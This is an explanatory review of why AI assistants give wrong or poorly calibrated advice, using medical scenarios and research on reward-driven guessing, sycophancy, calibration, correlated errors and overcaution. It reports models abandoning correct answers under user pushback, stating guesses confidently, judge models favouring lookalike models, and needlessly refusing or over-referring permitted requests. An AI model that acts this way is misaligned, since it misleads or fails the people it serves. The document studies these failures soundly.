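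In a ScienceAlert commentary, Xing argues that even with better benchmarks, companies would have commercial reasons to sell systems that guess, because users want confident answers to every question and checking an answer's reliability takes extra computation. Velldal, interviewed in Science Norway's *Why does AI keep making things up that aren't true?*, replies that people want clear answers only if they are right, though he agrees that an overcautious model would be of little use. Neither offers data on what users do when an assistant admits it doesn't know. If Xing is right, user approval would also reward guessing, and changing the accuracy score would remove only one of the two pressures.

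People asking for advice also don't state a penalty, and the woman with the painkiller won't write that a mistake loses nine points. Kalai and colleagues accept that questions without a stated rule are closer to real use. A model could therefore do well on their open rubrics and still fail to answer a question about drugs more cautiously than one about a politician's career.

### Sounding sure

Guessing is different from sounding sure. A grader that checks only the final answer gives the same score to "it's safe" and "I'm not certain, but I think it's safe". Rewarding correct answers can therefore explain why the assistant answers the woman instead of declining, but not why it leaves out the doubt.

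Reward models can supply that second pressure through the bias against hedging that Fein and colleagues found. After the researchers reduced that bias, each model scored direct wording higher when it could distinguish the right answer from the wrong one, and scored the hedge higher when it couldn't. The models evidently had some information about when a caveat was appropriate, but a general bias toward directness had masked it.

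The evidence about human raters is thinner. *The Polite Liar* (2025) claims that raters often choose a confident, slightly wrong answer over an accurate, hedged one, but it offers no new data and relies on a paper from 2020. A reward model's lower scores for hedged answers may reflect its raters' preferences or how developers selected the training examples.

### Calibration before and after post-training

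The best-known evidence that post-training damages calibration comes from results OpenAI published in 2023 for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, and it is now mainly of historical interest. As Kalai and colleagues recount, the pretrained model's confidence closely matched its accuracy, but matched it less well after reinforcement learning.

Some loss of calibration can be a side effect of removing falsehoods. A pretrained model whose training data doesn't include someone's birthday could spread its guesses evenly over the year and be perfectly calibrated, yet almost every date it gave would be wrong. Training it to say "I don't know" would disturb that calibration and make it more useful. The loss matters for advice when the model still answers but users can no longer judge from its confidence how far to trust it.

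In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) extended the comparison to newer models and open-ended questions. They asked each question many times and grouped the answers by meaning. If 70% of the answers meant "Paris", they took the model's confidence in Paris to be 70%, then checked whether answers with that much agreement were right 70% of the time. They tested models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters on four sets of questions. Pretrained models that answered in a word or a sentence were reliably well calibrated, but post-trained models were not.

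Pretrained models also lost their calibration when they reasoned step by step before answering, so post-training was not the only cause. Nakkiran and colleagues suggest that a model is calibrated when it can predict, before it starts writing, how likely it is to reach each answer, which is harder if the answer depends on a long chain of reasoning. Many current assistants reason this way, so poor calibration in a finished product doesn't by itself show that the reward caused it.

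Comparing models trained with different rewards tests the claim more directly. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) found that a model rewarded only for correctness was worse calibrated than models also rewarded for accurate confidence or abstention. The conversational format may also contribute to overconfidence. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites evidence that post-trained models are more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer from a user.

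A poorly calibrated model's confidence can still be useful. The consistency check in the SimpleQA experiment relied on agreement between two answers from post-trained models, and it still removed a third to two-thirds of their errors. If the assistant told the woman that the drugs were safe and then said the opposite when she asked again, she would have good reason to doubt both replies. Two matching answers would be mildly reassuring, but she still wouldn't know how likely the advice was to be right.

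## The case that the errors come from missing knowledge and incomplete questions

If the woman's painkiller reached the market recently, the model's training data may contain almost nothing about how it interacts with blood-pressure tablets. Changing the reward could teach the model to acknowledge that gap, but it wouldn't supply the missing fact. Gaps like this are the starting point of the case against blaming the reward. Models make errors even before anyone rewards them for being helpful, and some already tend to agree with the user. People also leave out details that any adviser would need.

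### Why pretraining alone produces errors

The proof that pretraining produces errors comes from the same researchers who blame test scores for guessing. Kalai and colleagues compare producing a valid statement with recognising one. In their recognition test, half the statements come from error-free training text and half are errors picked at random, and the task is to tell them apart. Any language model can take this test. It counts a statement as valid if it gives the statement a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. Their theorem then says

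error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

The error rate is how often the model's output is wrong, and the misclassification rate is how often the model fails the recognition test. |V| is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the gap between the share of real text that lies above the probability threshold and the share of the model's output that does.

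The factor of 2 comes from the two ways the model can fail the test. The first is to accept an error. Each error makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model writes an accepted error with a probability above 1/|E|, at least twice as often. The second is to reject a valid statement by giving it too little probability. A calibrated model puts about as much total probability below the threshold as the real text does. Each valid statement below the threshold can receive only a little of that probability, so the rest must go to errors. Both correction terms come from this second case.

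If the training text always gives a date for a birthday, a model can do no better than a coin toss at recognising the birthdays of people it has never read about, so its misclassification rate is 50%. Under the theorem, there are two valid answers, the true date and "I don't know", and 364 wrong dates. The error rate must therefore be at least 100% minus about half a percentage point, minus δ, which is about as bad as guessing dates blindly.

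### Facts that appear once

Kalai and colleagues also estimate how often a model will be asked about a fact that was missing from its training data. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in that data, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthday facts wrong.

A model could memorise facts it has seen once, so the errors fall on facts it has never seen. Facts seen once matter because they indicate how many others are missing altogether. Suppose a naturalist catches 100 butterflies, and 20 of them are each the only one of their species in the net. She should expect roughly a 20% chance that the next butterfly belongs to a species she hasn't caught. Kalai and colleagues build their proof on this estimate, which statisticians call Good–Turing.

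The 20% also comes with corrections. With 99% probability, the error rate is at least

s − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where s is the share of training examples whose fact appears only once, |E| is the number of wrong answers to each question, and N is the number of training examples. With a billion examples and perfect calibration, the 20% falls to about 19%. With a million examples it falls to about 8%, so the guarantee is weak for small collections of text.

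Adding "I don't know" to the training text doesn't remove the problem. A calibrated model learns to abstain about as often as the text does, but not necessarily when it lacks the answer.

The result covers arbitrary facts that a model can't infer from any pattern. A court's filing deadline or the dose of a rarely used drug is close to arbitrary, while a drug's effects may be partly predictable from those of similar drugs. The result doesn't explain some familiar errors. Models often invent references, for example, even though books and articles usually appear many times in training text. Kalai and colleagues suggest that neural networks may store such details poorly.

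### Agreement in pretrained models

Missing facts can't explain why a model would follow the user's guess in particular. Arguing that training for approval isn't to blame for this requires evidence that models also tend to agree with users before that training, and the first findings conflicted.

*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier, mixed findings on when in training models come to agree with users. In 2022, Perez and colleagues reported that large pretrained models already agreed with opinions that users stated, and that RLHF neither increased nor removed this tendency. In 2023, a rerun of one of their tests on OpenAI's pretrained models found little or no agreement. *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023) found that agreement in Google's PaLM models grew with model size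 and again after instruction tuning, a form of supervised fine-tuning. Sharma and colleagues followed one of the models from the 2022 study through reinforcement learning. It increasingly slanted its feedback and answers towards the user's views, but showed no clear trend in copying users' mistakes.

Yao and colleagues argue that these studies measured two behaviours. They tested 13 versions of open models, from pretraining to release, on multiple-choice questions. In one setup, the user included a claim such as "I think the answer is B" with the question. In another, the user objected after the model had answered.

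For the first arrangement, they separated the lead, which is how strongly the model prefers its own answer to the suggested one, from the push, which is how much the suggestion reduces that lead. Both are on a logarithmic scale, where a lead of 2 means the model rates its own answer about seven times as likely as the suggested one. A push of 1 would not change that answer, but it would change one with a lead of 0.5. Within each model, the push varied much less than the lead, so whether an answer changed depended mostly on the size of the lead.

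Missing knowledge contributes to sycophancy. When a model has little information about a drug, its top answer is only slightly more probable than the alternatives, so even a weak hint from the user can change it.

Every pretrained model moved towards claims in the question, and a professor's claim generally moved it more than an unreliable stranger's. But mentioning an option without endorsing it had at least half the effect of the professor's statement, so much of the movement was not deference to anyone. Post-training widened the differences between sources in three of the model families and left them roughly unchanged in the Llama 3.1 family.

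Objections after the answer had a different effect. When the user wrote "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the pretrained models mostly kept their correct answers, while the released models abandoned more than half of the answers they held loosely and between 6% and 52% of the ones they held most firmly. So if the assistant agrees with the man with chest pain when he suggests indigestion in his first message, the cause may be pretraining, but if it backs down when he objects to its advice to go to hospital, the cause is more likely to be post-training.

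That division is less clear in a larger comparison. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (Huang and Cai, 2026) examined 741 model versions from 30 lines of development. Each model was given a short moral story, such as one about someone putting peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly allergy, along with a first verdict that the researchers had written for it. A user then disagreed, questioned the verdict or made a neutral remark. In most lines, the models both followed stated opinions and gave way to bare challenges before post-training. The two studies may not measure the same tendency, because they used different kinds of question and only Yao and colleagues let the models choose their own first answers.

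A model may also have been trained on examples of assistant behavior before post-training begins. In OLMo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters, yielding rose sharply during a late phase of pretraining that introduced instruction-style data. Before that phase, an opposing opinion raised the chance of a changed verdict by 24 percentage points more than a neutral remark did. After 2,000 steps of the phase, the difference was 59 points. Another model, Apertus, yielded little until supervised fine-tuning. Text from the open internet therefore can't fully explain the yielding in either model.

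A difference in the number of training examples similarly complicates the stage-by-stage comparison by Yang and colleagues, which found most sycophancy in place before preference training. They identified a pattern of internal activity associated with sycophancy and measured how strongly each training dataset evoked it. In every model family, the four highest-scoring datasets came from supervised fine-tuning. But the models also saw between 7 and 43 times as many examples in that stage as in preference training.

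But frontier models that had been through preference training wrote a sizeable portion of those fine-tuning examples, so raters' approval could have influenced the open models indirectly. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule this out. They also found that the preferred answers evoked the sycophantic pattern more strongly than the rejected ones in all three families, as we would expect if the approval argument is right.

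### What people leave out

Even a model with complete medical knowledge can't use a symptom the user doesn't mention. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, ran a randomised study with 1,298 adults in the UK. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios and agreed on the right course of action for each, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. Participants imagined themselves in a scenario, decided what to do and named the conditions they had considered. They used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while the control group used whatever they would normally use at home.

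The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models. The share of cases in which each model named at least one relevant condition dropped once a person stood between it and the scenario:

| Model | Given the full scenario | In conversation with a participant |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% |

Participants using these models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of their final answers, so many had also seen a correct suggestion and not used it. The models suggested an average of 2.21 possible conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Of the conditions that participants listed, 38.7% were correct, barely better than the models' full set of suggestions. The control group was better at naming conditions than the people with an AI assistant, and about as good at choosing what to do.

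Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16 of them, the participant's first message contained only part of the necessary information, and in nine of those the participant never added more symptoms. Some participants asked narrow questions, such as "Could this be related to stress?", which limited what the model was likely to consider. Two participants appeared to judge the advice partly by treating the model as a person, and one of them remarked that it "seemed pretty confident".

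Some errors had causes other than missing details. Two people sent very similar descriptions of a bleed around the brain, and the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Even with the full scenario, the models chose the right course of action only 56.3% of the time on average, and incomplete questions cannot explain those failures. The gap between model and user therefore strongly supports the incomplete-questions explanation for errors in diagnosis, but supports it less for errors in the decision that matters most, which is whether to seek help and how soon.

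Participants in every group, including the control group, tended to underestimate how urgent the scenario was. Without a control group, researchers might have blamed the models for this. The data come from 2024, and newer models may ask better questions, but higher scores on medical exams would not be evidence that they do. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on exam questions about a scenario's conditions while fewer than 20% of its users got the scenario right. Simulated patients, played by a language model, also did better than the real participants, and their results predicted those of real people poorly.

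### When the model has the fact

A model can also have the necessary information and fail to use it. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) wrote descriptions that fitted two similar scientists, then added a fact that ruled one out. Eight set-ups of models from four companies chose wrongly or invented an answer in 2.5% to 37.2% of cases. In many of these cases, the models had correctly answered separate questions about the relevant facts.

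Hu and colleagues attribute this to associations that are common in pretraining text and override the detail that should decide the answer. They tested models on 500 everyday choices where a familiar association pointed to an option that wouldn't work, and found similar errors. Gemini got 3.6% wrong and DeepSeek 36.4%. The questions were designed to cause these errors, so the rates don't describe ordinary use.

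If the same thing happens in medical advice, the man could mention that his pain has spread to his arm and the model could still suggest indigestion, because written text so often links indigestion with chest discomfort after dinner. His message would be complete, and the model would have learned what arm pain can mean. A reward for agreement wouldn't be needed to explain the error. But Hu and colleagues tested only finished models, so they can't rule out that post-training played a part.

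### Why these errors are still predictable

If most bad advice begins with a missing fact or a missing symptom, the errors would still be predictable in one important sense, because they would cluster under conditions people could identify in advance. A developer can estimate which drugs appear rarely in the training text. A doctor can list what an adviser must know about chest pain before offering reassurance, and a tester can leave those details out and see whether the assistant asks for them.

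This kind of prediction identifies where errors will occur but not their direction. A model trained on no text about the woman's painkiller might wrongly call the combination either safe or dangerous. Predicting false reassurance would require more information, for example that most drug combinations in the training text are harmless.

Post-training also affects what a model does when it lacks information. The theorem about pretraining applies to a model that reproduces the patterns of its training text. A model that answered "I don't know" to everything would make no false statements, but it would be useless and badly calibrated. Between these extremes, developers can train a model to guess, abstain or ask a question. Doctors interview patients because patients often don't know which symptoms matter, and Bean and colleagues argue that assistants for the public will need the same skill. The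 usual way of scoring tests discourages this because asking a question earns no credit.

Huang and Cai give a reason to look at post-training even when a model's tendency to yield to opposing opinions starts earlier. For models that went through supervised fine-tuning, they tried to predict the moral questions on which each released model would yield most. After they accounted for how the models behaved without pressure, using the version from just after preference training removed 85–98% of the remaining prediction error, while using the pretrained model removed at most 15%. The questions on which a model yields therefore depend largely on its later training, though how much it yields may be partly inherited.

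So both sides can expect the assistant to go wrong on the new painkiller and on the man's short message. They disagree about whether to blame the missing information or the training that left the model likely to answer without it. More data, web search or a better intake form would supply the missing information. But if training is the main cause, the model will keep guessing about whatever it still doesn't know until its training changes.

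## The case that most errors are inconsistent rather than systematic

Suppose the man with chest pain sends the same message to an assistant 30 times. In 18 replies it tells him to get medical help at once, and in 12 it says he probably has indigestion. The assistant's training and knowledge were the same each time, so neither can fully explain why the replies differ. On the third view, most errors on difficult questions are inconsistent in this way, and asking again will often produce a better answer.

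The main evidence comes from Hägele and colleagues, who measured how much of a model's error is variance rather than bias. They add up the variance over all the questions in a test and divide by the total error. A result of 0 means the model fails in the same way on every attempt, and a result near 1 means almost all its error comes from differences between attempts.

If a model answers a yes-or-no question wrong on a fraction p of its attempts, its squared bias is p² and its variance is p(1 − p). These add up to a total error of p, so variance makes up a fraction 1 − p of the total.

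### Longer reasoning and less consistent errors

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the open Qwen3 models in the summer of 2025, and newer models have since overtaken all of them. The tests covered difficult science, general knowledge, repairs to real software, and questions about AI safety, such as how a model would respond to being disconnected. Each model attempted each question at least 30 times. In the science and general-knowledge tests, the researchers also varied the worked examples before each question, so the variance includes the effect of changing those examples.

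Variance made up a larger share of the error on questions that the models reasoned about for longer. In the software tests, that share rose with the number of actions a model took.

Models tend to reason for longer about harder questions, so difficulty might explain this pattern. To check, Hägele and colleagues compared attempts at the same question that used more reasoning than the median with attempts that used less. The two groups were about equally accurate, but variance made up a much larger share of the error in the longer attempts. Giving models a larger reasoning budget, by contrast, improved accuracy and slightly reduced the share of variance in every model except Sonnet 4.

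If the same pattern holds for advice, an assistant's mistakes about a complicated contract should vary more than its mistakes about a simple one. Xiao and colleagues got consistent answers to most of their respiratory questions, which suggests that some advice is fairly stable. But those questions may have needed less reasoning, and consistency between two answers doesn't measure how much of the error is due to variance.

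### Larger models and repeated answers

Among Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters, larger models made more consistent errors on easy general-knowledge questions, with variance accounting for a smaller share of their error. On the hardest questions, that share tended to rise with model size, though the trend was noisy.

In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained very small models, with 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a curved surface. Larger models had less bias and less variance, but bias fell much faster, meaning that the models improved more quickly at learning where to go than at getting there reliably.

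Averaging repeated answers reduces variance more dependably. In the o4-mini experiment, averaging 32 answers, the largest group size tested, cut variance to about one thirty-second of that for a single answer. The researchers note that averaging is often impractical for a system that acts in the world, because it usually can't undo one attempt before making another. Averaging is more practical for advice, since the man can send his message several times before he decides what to do.

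### Why flawed training objectives still matter

Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a goal nobody trained for, and that flawed training objectives deserve relatively more attention. As models improve, they should vary less and follow their training objective more closely. If that objective differs from what the designers wanted, following it more closely won't remove the resulting error, which could come to dominate.

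The researchers believe that their tasks had no meaningful flaw of this kind, because they wanted correct science answers or working software and could measure success directly. In advice, a rater may approve of a reply that would harm the person who acts on it. The experiments therefore leave out the condition under which training for approval is supposed to produce systematic errors.

### Criticisms and revisions

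In the abstract for ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, Hägele and colleagues called their measure "incoherence". Critics objected that the word suggests muddled or self-contradictory reasoning. Under the formula for yes-or-no questions, a model that is wrong once in every thousand attempts would score 99.9% for incoherence, while a model that gave the same wrong answer every time would score 0. One of the researchers accepted that the word had caused confusion, and the revised paper uses "error-incoherence" instead.

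Critics also said that the paper made too much of the results on model size, because in many of the tests larger models' errors were at least as consistent as smaller models'. The researchers replied that two of their three settings showed a clear link between greater intelligence and less consistent errors. These were the experiment with very small models and a survey in which people ranked AI models, animals, humans and organisations by intelligence or coherence. The survey recorded people's impressions rather than measured errors. In their revised blog post, Hägele and colleagues describe the relationship with intelligence as inconsistent.

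The finding about reasoning length is firmer, but its cause is uncertain. On some questions, a short argument might lead to only one or two of the answer options, while a long argument could lead to any of them. Longer attempts would then produce more varied answers because of the question, even if long reasoning did not make the model less reliable. Comparing attempts at the same question doesn't rule this out.

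Harder questions produce more mistakes, but more mistakes do not necessarily mean that variance makes up a larger share of the error. On a yes-or-no question that the model gets wrong with probability p, that share is 1 − p, so it falls as mistakes become more frequent. The greater number of mistakes therefore does not make the finding trivial, as some readers thought it did.

Another critic argued that the measure combines failures that need different remedies. In a long conversation, the man might mention early that the pain has spread to his arm, and the assistant might not use that detail when it advises him. It might never ask about his arm. Or it might consider the arm pain and still misjudge the risk. The critic proposed repeating the important fact just before the decision, or prompting the model to ask for more information, to see which failures disappear. The critic reported no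 results from these tests. The distinction matters for advice because an assistant that almost never asks about missing symptoms has a systematic fault even if its recommendations vary.

### Errors that vary but lean one way

An error can vary between attempts and still have a predictable direction. Suppose an assistant wrongly reassures people 40% of the time and never alarms anyone needlessly. Its squared bias is 0.4² = 0.16, and its variance is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. Variance therefore makes up 60% of its error, even though every mistake leaves someone less cautious than they should be.

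The same is true of any one-sided mistake that occurs on fewer than half of attempts. If the assistant wrongly reassured people 5% of the time, variance would make up 95% of its error. A majority vote among 11 answers would reduce the 40% error rate to about 25%, but every remaining mistake would be false reassurance.

Scoring answers only as right or wrong hides this lean. An assistant that gave false reassurance in 20% of its answers and false alarms in another 20% would also be wrong 40% of the time, and variance would again make up 60% of its error. To tell the two assistants apart, a tester could score false reassurance as +1, a false alarm as −1 and a correct answer as 0. The one-sided assistant would then average 0.4 and the balanced one 0, so all of the balanced assistant's error would count as variance. The science and general-knowledge tests could not reveal such a lean, because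 their wrong options are no more or less cautious than the right ones.

Training could therefore make advice err in a predictable direction even if most of the error is variance. For example, it might raise the chance of false reassurance from 10% to 40% when a user suggests that their symptoms are indigestion. Nobody could predict a particular reply, but a tester could find the effect by comparing many replies with and without the suggestion. Hägele and colleagues' results do count against the stronger claim that a badly trained model will give the same bad answer every time.

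### Do different models make the same mistakes?

If wrong answers had no pattern, two models that both missed a question would choose the same wrong option only as often as chance allows. Bradley (2024), in *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, reported that models' incorrect answers were instead systematically correlated. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured this on two large collections of multiple-choice results:

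| Collection | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer when both were wrong | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42.3% | 12.7% |

The chance rates differ because most Hugging Face questions had ten options, while HELM questions had four. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, and so did pairs of more accurate models, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for whether the models came from the same company.

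The chance rate is calculated as if every wrong option were equally likely to be chosen, which is rarely true. Some options reflect common misunderstandings, and people might converge on them too. The high rates of agreement show that the errors have a pattern, but not whether it comes from the questions, the pretraining text or the rewards used in later training.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure that allows for accuracy. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will agree on at least 81% of questions simply because both are right. The researchers therefore calculate

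similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Goel and colleagues scored how alike two models' mistakes are, with 0 meaning that the models agree as often as independent models of the same accuracy would. Across 130 models, more accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when the researchers compared only models from different developers. In a preliminary analysis, the trend was stronger among instruction-tuned models. This suggests that post-training may make errors more alike, but the researchers did not compare different rewards.

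Newer models also share mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, 305 multiple-choice questions about Colombian law. The researchers report that models which missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. They do not give a chance rate, but with four options, two models choosing wrong answers at random would match a third of the time. This comparison is loose because the researchers do not explain how they combined results for larger groups of models.

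A majority vote among the 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, compared with 90.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the correct answer was often outvoted. The models' average accuracy was about 75%, so a person who didn't know which was best would have done better with the vote than with a model picked at random. Manrique and colleagues' conclusion that voting does not help because the models fail together is therefore too strong. The vote also gave weak models the same weight as strong ones, which could partly explain why it scored lower than Gemini.

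Two assistants can make the same mistake even if each answers inconsistently. For example, each might wrongly suggest indigestion on 40% of attempts and recommend urgent care on the rest. Whenever both were wrong, they would be wrong in the same way.

### Asking a second model

A second model is most useful when it fails on different questions from the first. If two assistants are each right 80% of the time, both will be wrong on 4% of questions if their errors are independent, but might both be wrong on 12% if they tend to get the same questions wrong. The table shows how often their answer would be right when they agree. The figures for four-option questions assume that when both models are wrong, independent models choose the same wrong answer only as often as chance predicts, while models with shared errors do so 60% of the time, as in HELM.

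| | Four options | Yes or no |
|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 98% | 94% |
| Shared errors | 91% | 86% |

The 12% is an illustration, but it shows why the man should find agreement between assistants less reassuring than it seems. His choice between staying at home and going to hospital is closer to a yes-or-no question, where two wrong answers always match. If the assistants share errors, agreement from a second one would raise the chance that the advice was right only from 80% to 86%.

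Disagreement is more useful because it means at least one of the assistants is wrong. It can also expose a mistake that one model makes every time, which asking that model again would not reveal. The man still wouldn't know which answer to trust, but he would have a reason to call a doctor before deciding to stay at home.

Asking a second model to check the first one's answer has a similar weakness. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to mark other models, and found that it overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself because it marked their wrong answers as correct when it had made the same mistake. Goel and colleagues found that models acting as judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own. One large Qwen model judged a smaller Qwen model to be right 71% of the time and a Llama model 67% of the time, although on multiple-choice questions the Llama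 model was right 51% of the time and the smaller Qwen model 41%.

These studies used test questions, so they do not measure what happens when someone describes the same symptoms to several assistants. If a man tells each one that he probably has indigestion and leaves out the pain in his arm, they all get the same hint and incomplete description. He would get more independent opinions by leaving out his guess and describing all his symptoms, although the assistants could still make the same mistake about what those symptoms mean.

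## The case that training also pushes towards excessive caution

If the man's chest pain came from lifting boxes, an assistant that told him to call an ambulance would be giving him bad advice too. Developers train models to be harmless as well as helpful, and some researchers think this makes them refuse, hedge, advise against acting and refer people to professionals needlessly. Such errors would be systematic, but most would involve excessive caution rather than the false reassurance that training for approval is supposed to produce.

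Training could produce excessive caution through the same mechanism as agreement. A rater who reads "you can stay at home" can picture the harm if it is wrong, but is less likely to picture the wasted day and the bill that may follow "go to hospital". If raters therefore choose the cautious reply slightly more often, training could amplify that preference too.

### Telling cases apart and deciding when to warn

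A model that warns often may be bad at recognising danger, or it may recognise danger well but warn at the slightest sign of it. Signal detection theory, a method from psychology, separates these explanations by measuring both discriminability, which is how well the model distinguishes dangerous cases from safe ones, and response bias, which is how readily it warns.

Suppose 1,000 people describe chest pain to an assistant, and 100 of them are having emergencies. The assistant gives each message a danger score and warns everyone whose score is above a fixed line. The scores form two bell curves, each with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 for the 900 harmless cases and on 2 for the emergencies. Because the curves overlap, the assistant will misclassify some people wherever the line is set.

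| Line for warning | Emergencies missed | False alarms | Total errors | Total harm if a miss counts 50 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 20 | 70 | 2,520 |
| 1 | 16 | 143 | 159 | 943 |
| 0 | 2 | 450 | 452 | 550 |

Let H be the share of emergencies that get a warning and F the share of harmless cases that get one. Then

discriminability: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

response bias: c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

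where z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 97.7% becomes 2. In all three rows d′ is 2, because the assistant is equally good at reading the messages. Only c changes, from 1 to 0 to −1, and a lower c means a greater readiness to warn. To reduce one kind of error without increasing the other, the assistant would need better discriminability. With a d′ of 3, it could still miss only two emergencies while cutting its false alarms from 450 to 143.

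The bottom row does the least harm of the three if a missed heart attack is 50 times as bad as a needless trip, even though it alarms half of the people who have nothing seriously wrong. A grader that counted every error equally would choose the top row, which misses half the emergencies. A large number of false alarms is therefore weak evidence that training has made a model too cautious, unless someone also specifies how much harm a false alarm does. That harm isn't trivial. *CARE-Bench* (2026), a test of triage advice for patients, cites research linking crowded emergency departments to delayed care and worse outcomes.

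### What a system prompt changes

Developers can change how readily a model refuses requests without retraining it, by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (Gupta and Tanwisuth, 2026) tested 13 models on the same requests under 72 system prompts. The prompts set eight priorities, such as answering directly, refusing or asking for clarification, at three levels of detail. Some requests were unsafe, and others were safe but sounded alarming. Refusing an unsafe request counted as a hit, and refusing a safe one counted as a false alarm.

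All 13 models refused more readily under prompts that stressed refusal than under prompts that stressed direct answers, with an average c of 0.302 versus 0.553. At a d′ of 2.4, close to the study's average, that difference would mean refusing about 82% of unsafe requests instead of 74%, and about 7% of safe ones instead of 4%. Whether the prompt stressed refusal or direct answers accounted for 29% of the variation in c that other factors left unexplained, but only 8% of the corresponding variation in d′. More detailed instructions lowered c from 0.506 to 0.363 but barely changed d′, which varied mainly by model.

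A developer who adds "if in doubt, refuse" to a system prompt should therefore expect to trade one kind of mistake for another. Gupta and Tanwisuth did not train any models, so their results don't show whether harmlessness training has the same effect. Their unsafe requests came from people seeking harmful help, not from patients in danger. They also tested the three commercial models, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on only 28 to 30 requests each. A small Llama model classified the responses, and a human rater who checked 105 of them agreed with the final label for 69%.

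Prompts that stressed clarification raised the share of responses asking for more information from 32.3% to 47.4%. That matters for the man with chest pain, because his short message leaves out most of the details that would distinguish an emergency from a harmless case. Asking about his arm could help the assistant tell the two apart, which lowering its threshold for warning cannot do.

### Needless refusals

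Outright refusal of ordinary medical questions is now rare. *HealMed* (2026) put open-ended questions to four commercial models in nine languages. GPT-4o refused 0.44% of the time, mostly in Swahili and Zulu. GPT-5.4 refused 0.06% of the time, and Gemini 3 Flash never refused. These figures count a reply as a refusal only if it had no substantive information, so they would not include a reply with one useful sentence among many warnings.

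Refusal is more common when a model has to carry out an instruction. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) tested 72 models on instructions for a healthcare robot. On average, the models refused 11.9% of the harmless instructions. Most refused less than 10%, but Claude Opus 4.6 refused 33.5%. Models that refused more harmless instructions were not noticeably better at refusing harmful ones. If the models differed only in how readily they refused, those that refused more harmless instructions should also have refused more harmful ones, so they probably also differed in how well they could tell the two apart.

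### Needless referrals

The evidence of excessive caution is stronger for referrals. *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice* (Kopka, He and Feufel, 2026) tested 22 of OpenAI's models on 45 symptom descriptions that real people had posted online. Each model assessed each case ten times, choosing between emergency care, a doctor's appointment and self-care, and two physicians set the correct answers. Every model tended to choose more urgent care than the physicians had. GPT-5.2, in its reasoning mode, made 217 errors in 450 attempts, and in 216 of them it chose care that was too urgent.

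Part of this comes from the urgency scale, because an error on a self-care case can only be too urgent. But GPT-5.2 had only 130 attempts at self-care cases and made no errors on the emergencies, so at least 87 of its errors must have been on cases that needed an ordinary appointment, where it could have erred either way. It recommended emergency care in all of those, with at most one exception. GPT-5.2 therefore did tend to overstate urgency, at least relative to the two physicians' judgement.

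Asking the 22 models each question ten times and taking the majority answer did not improve their average accuracy. Taking the least urgent of the ten answers raised it by 4 percentage points, as one would expect if most errors overstate urgency. However, Kopka and colleagues included only two emergencies, so their test could barely measure the danger of always taking the least urgent answer.

The tendency to overstate urgency also differs between models from the same company. Only 69% of o4-mini-high's errors overstated the urgency, compared with over 99% of GPT-5.2's. The difference presumably comes from something OpenAI changed between the models, but the study did not look for the cause.

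*Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared five older models with physicians in judging whether patients could manage at home, needed a visit, or needed a test or referral. Most of the models recommended unnecessary care more often than the physicians did. The comparison slightly favours the physicians, because the majority view of three of them defined the right answer.

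The researchers also rewrote the cases, changing or removing the patient's gender, or making the language more colourful or more anxious. This often made the models more likely to recommend unnecessary care. On cases where the physicians' majority recommendation stayed the same, rewriting lowered the models' accuracy by between 1.3 and 14.2 percentage points, while the physicians' accuracy rose by 0.8 points. Gourabathina and colleagues suggest that training for helpfulness, harmlessness and human preferences may explain the models' behaviour, since it doesn't explicitly weigh clinical trade-offs. They did not compare models trained in different ways.

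### Advice to do nothing

The best evidence that later training produces this kind of bias comes from moral dilemmas. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared answers from GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1 with answers from people in the United States on dilemmas such as whether to permit an assisted suicide and whether to report wrongdoing at work. The models' answers favoured inaction more often than people's did, a tendency psychologists call omission bias.

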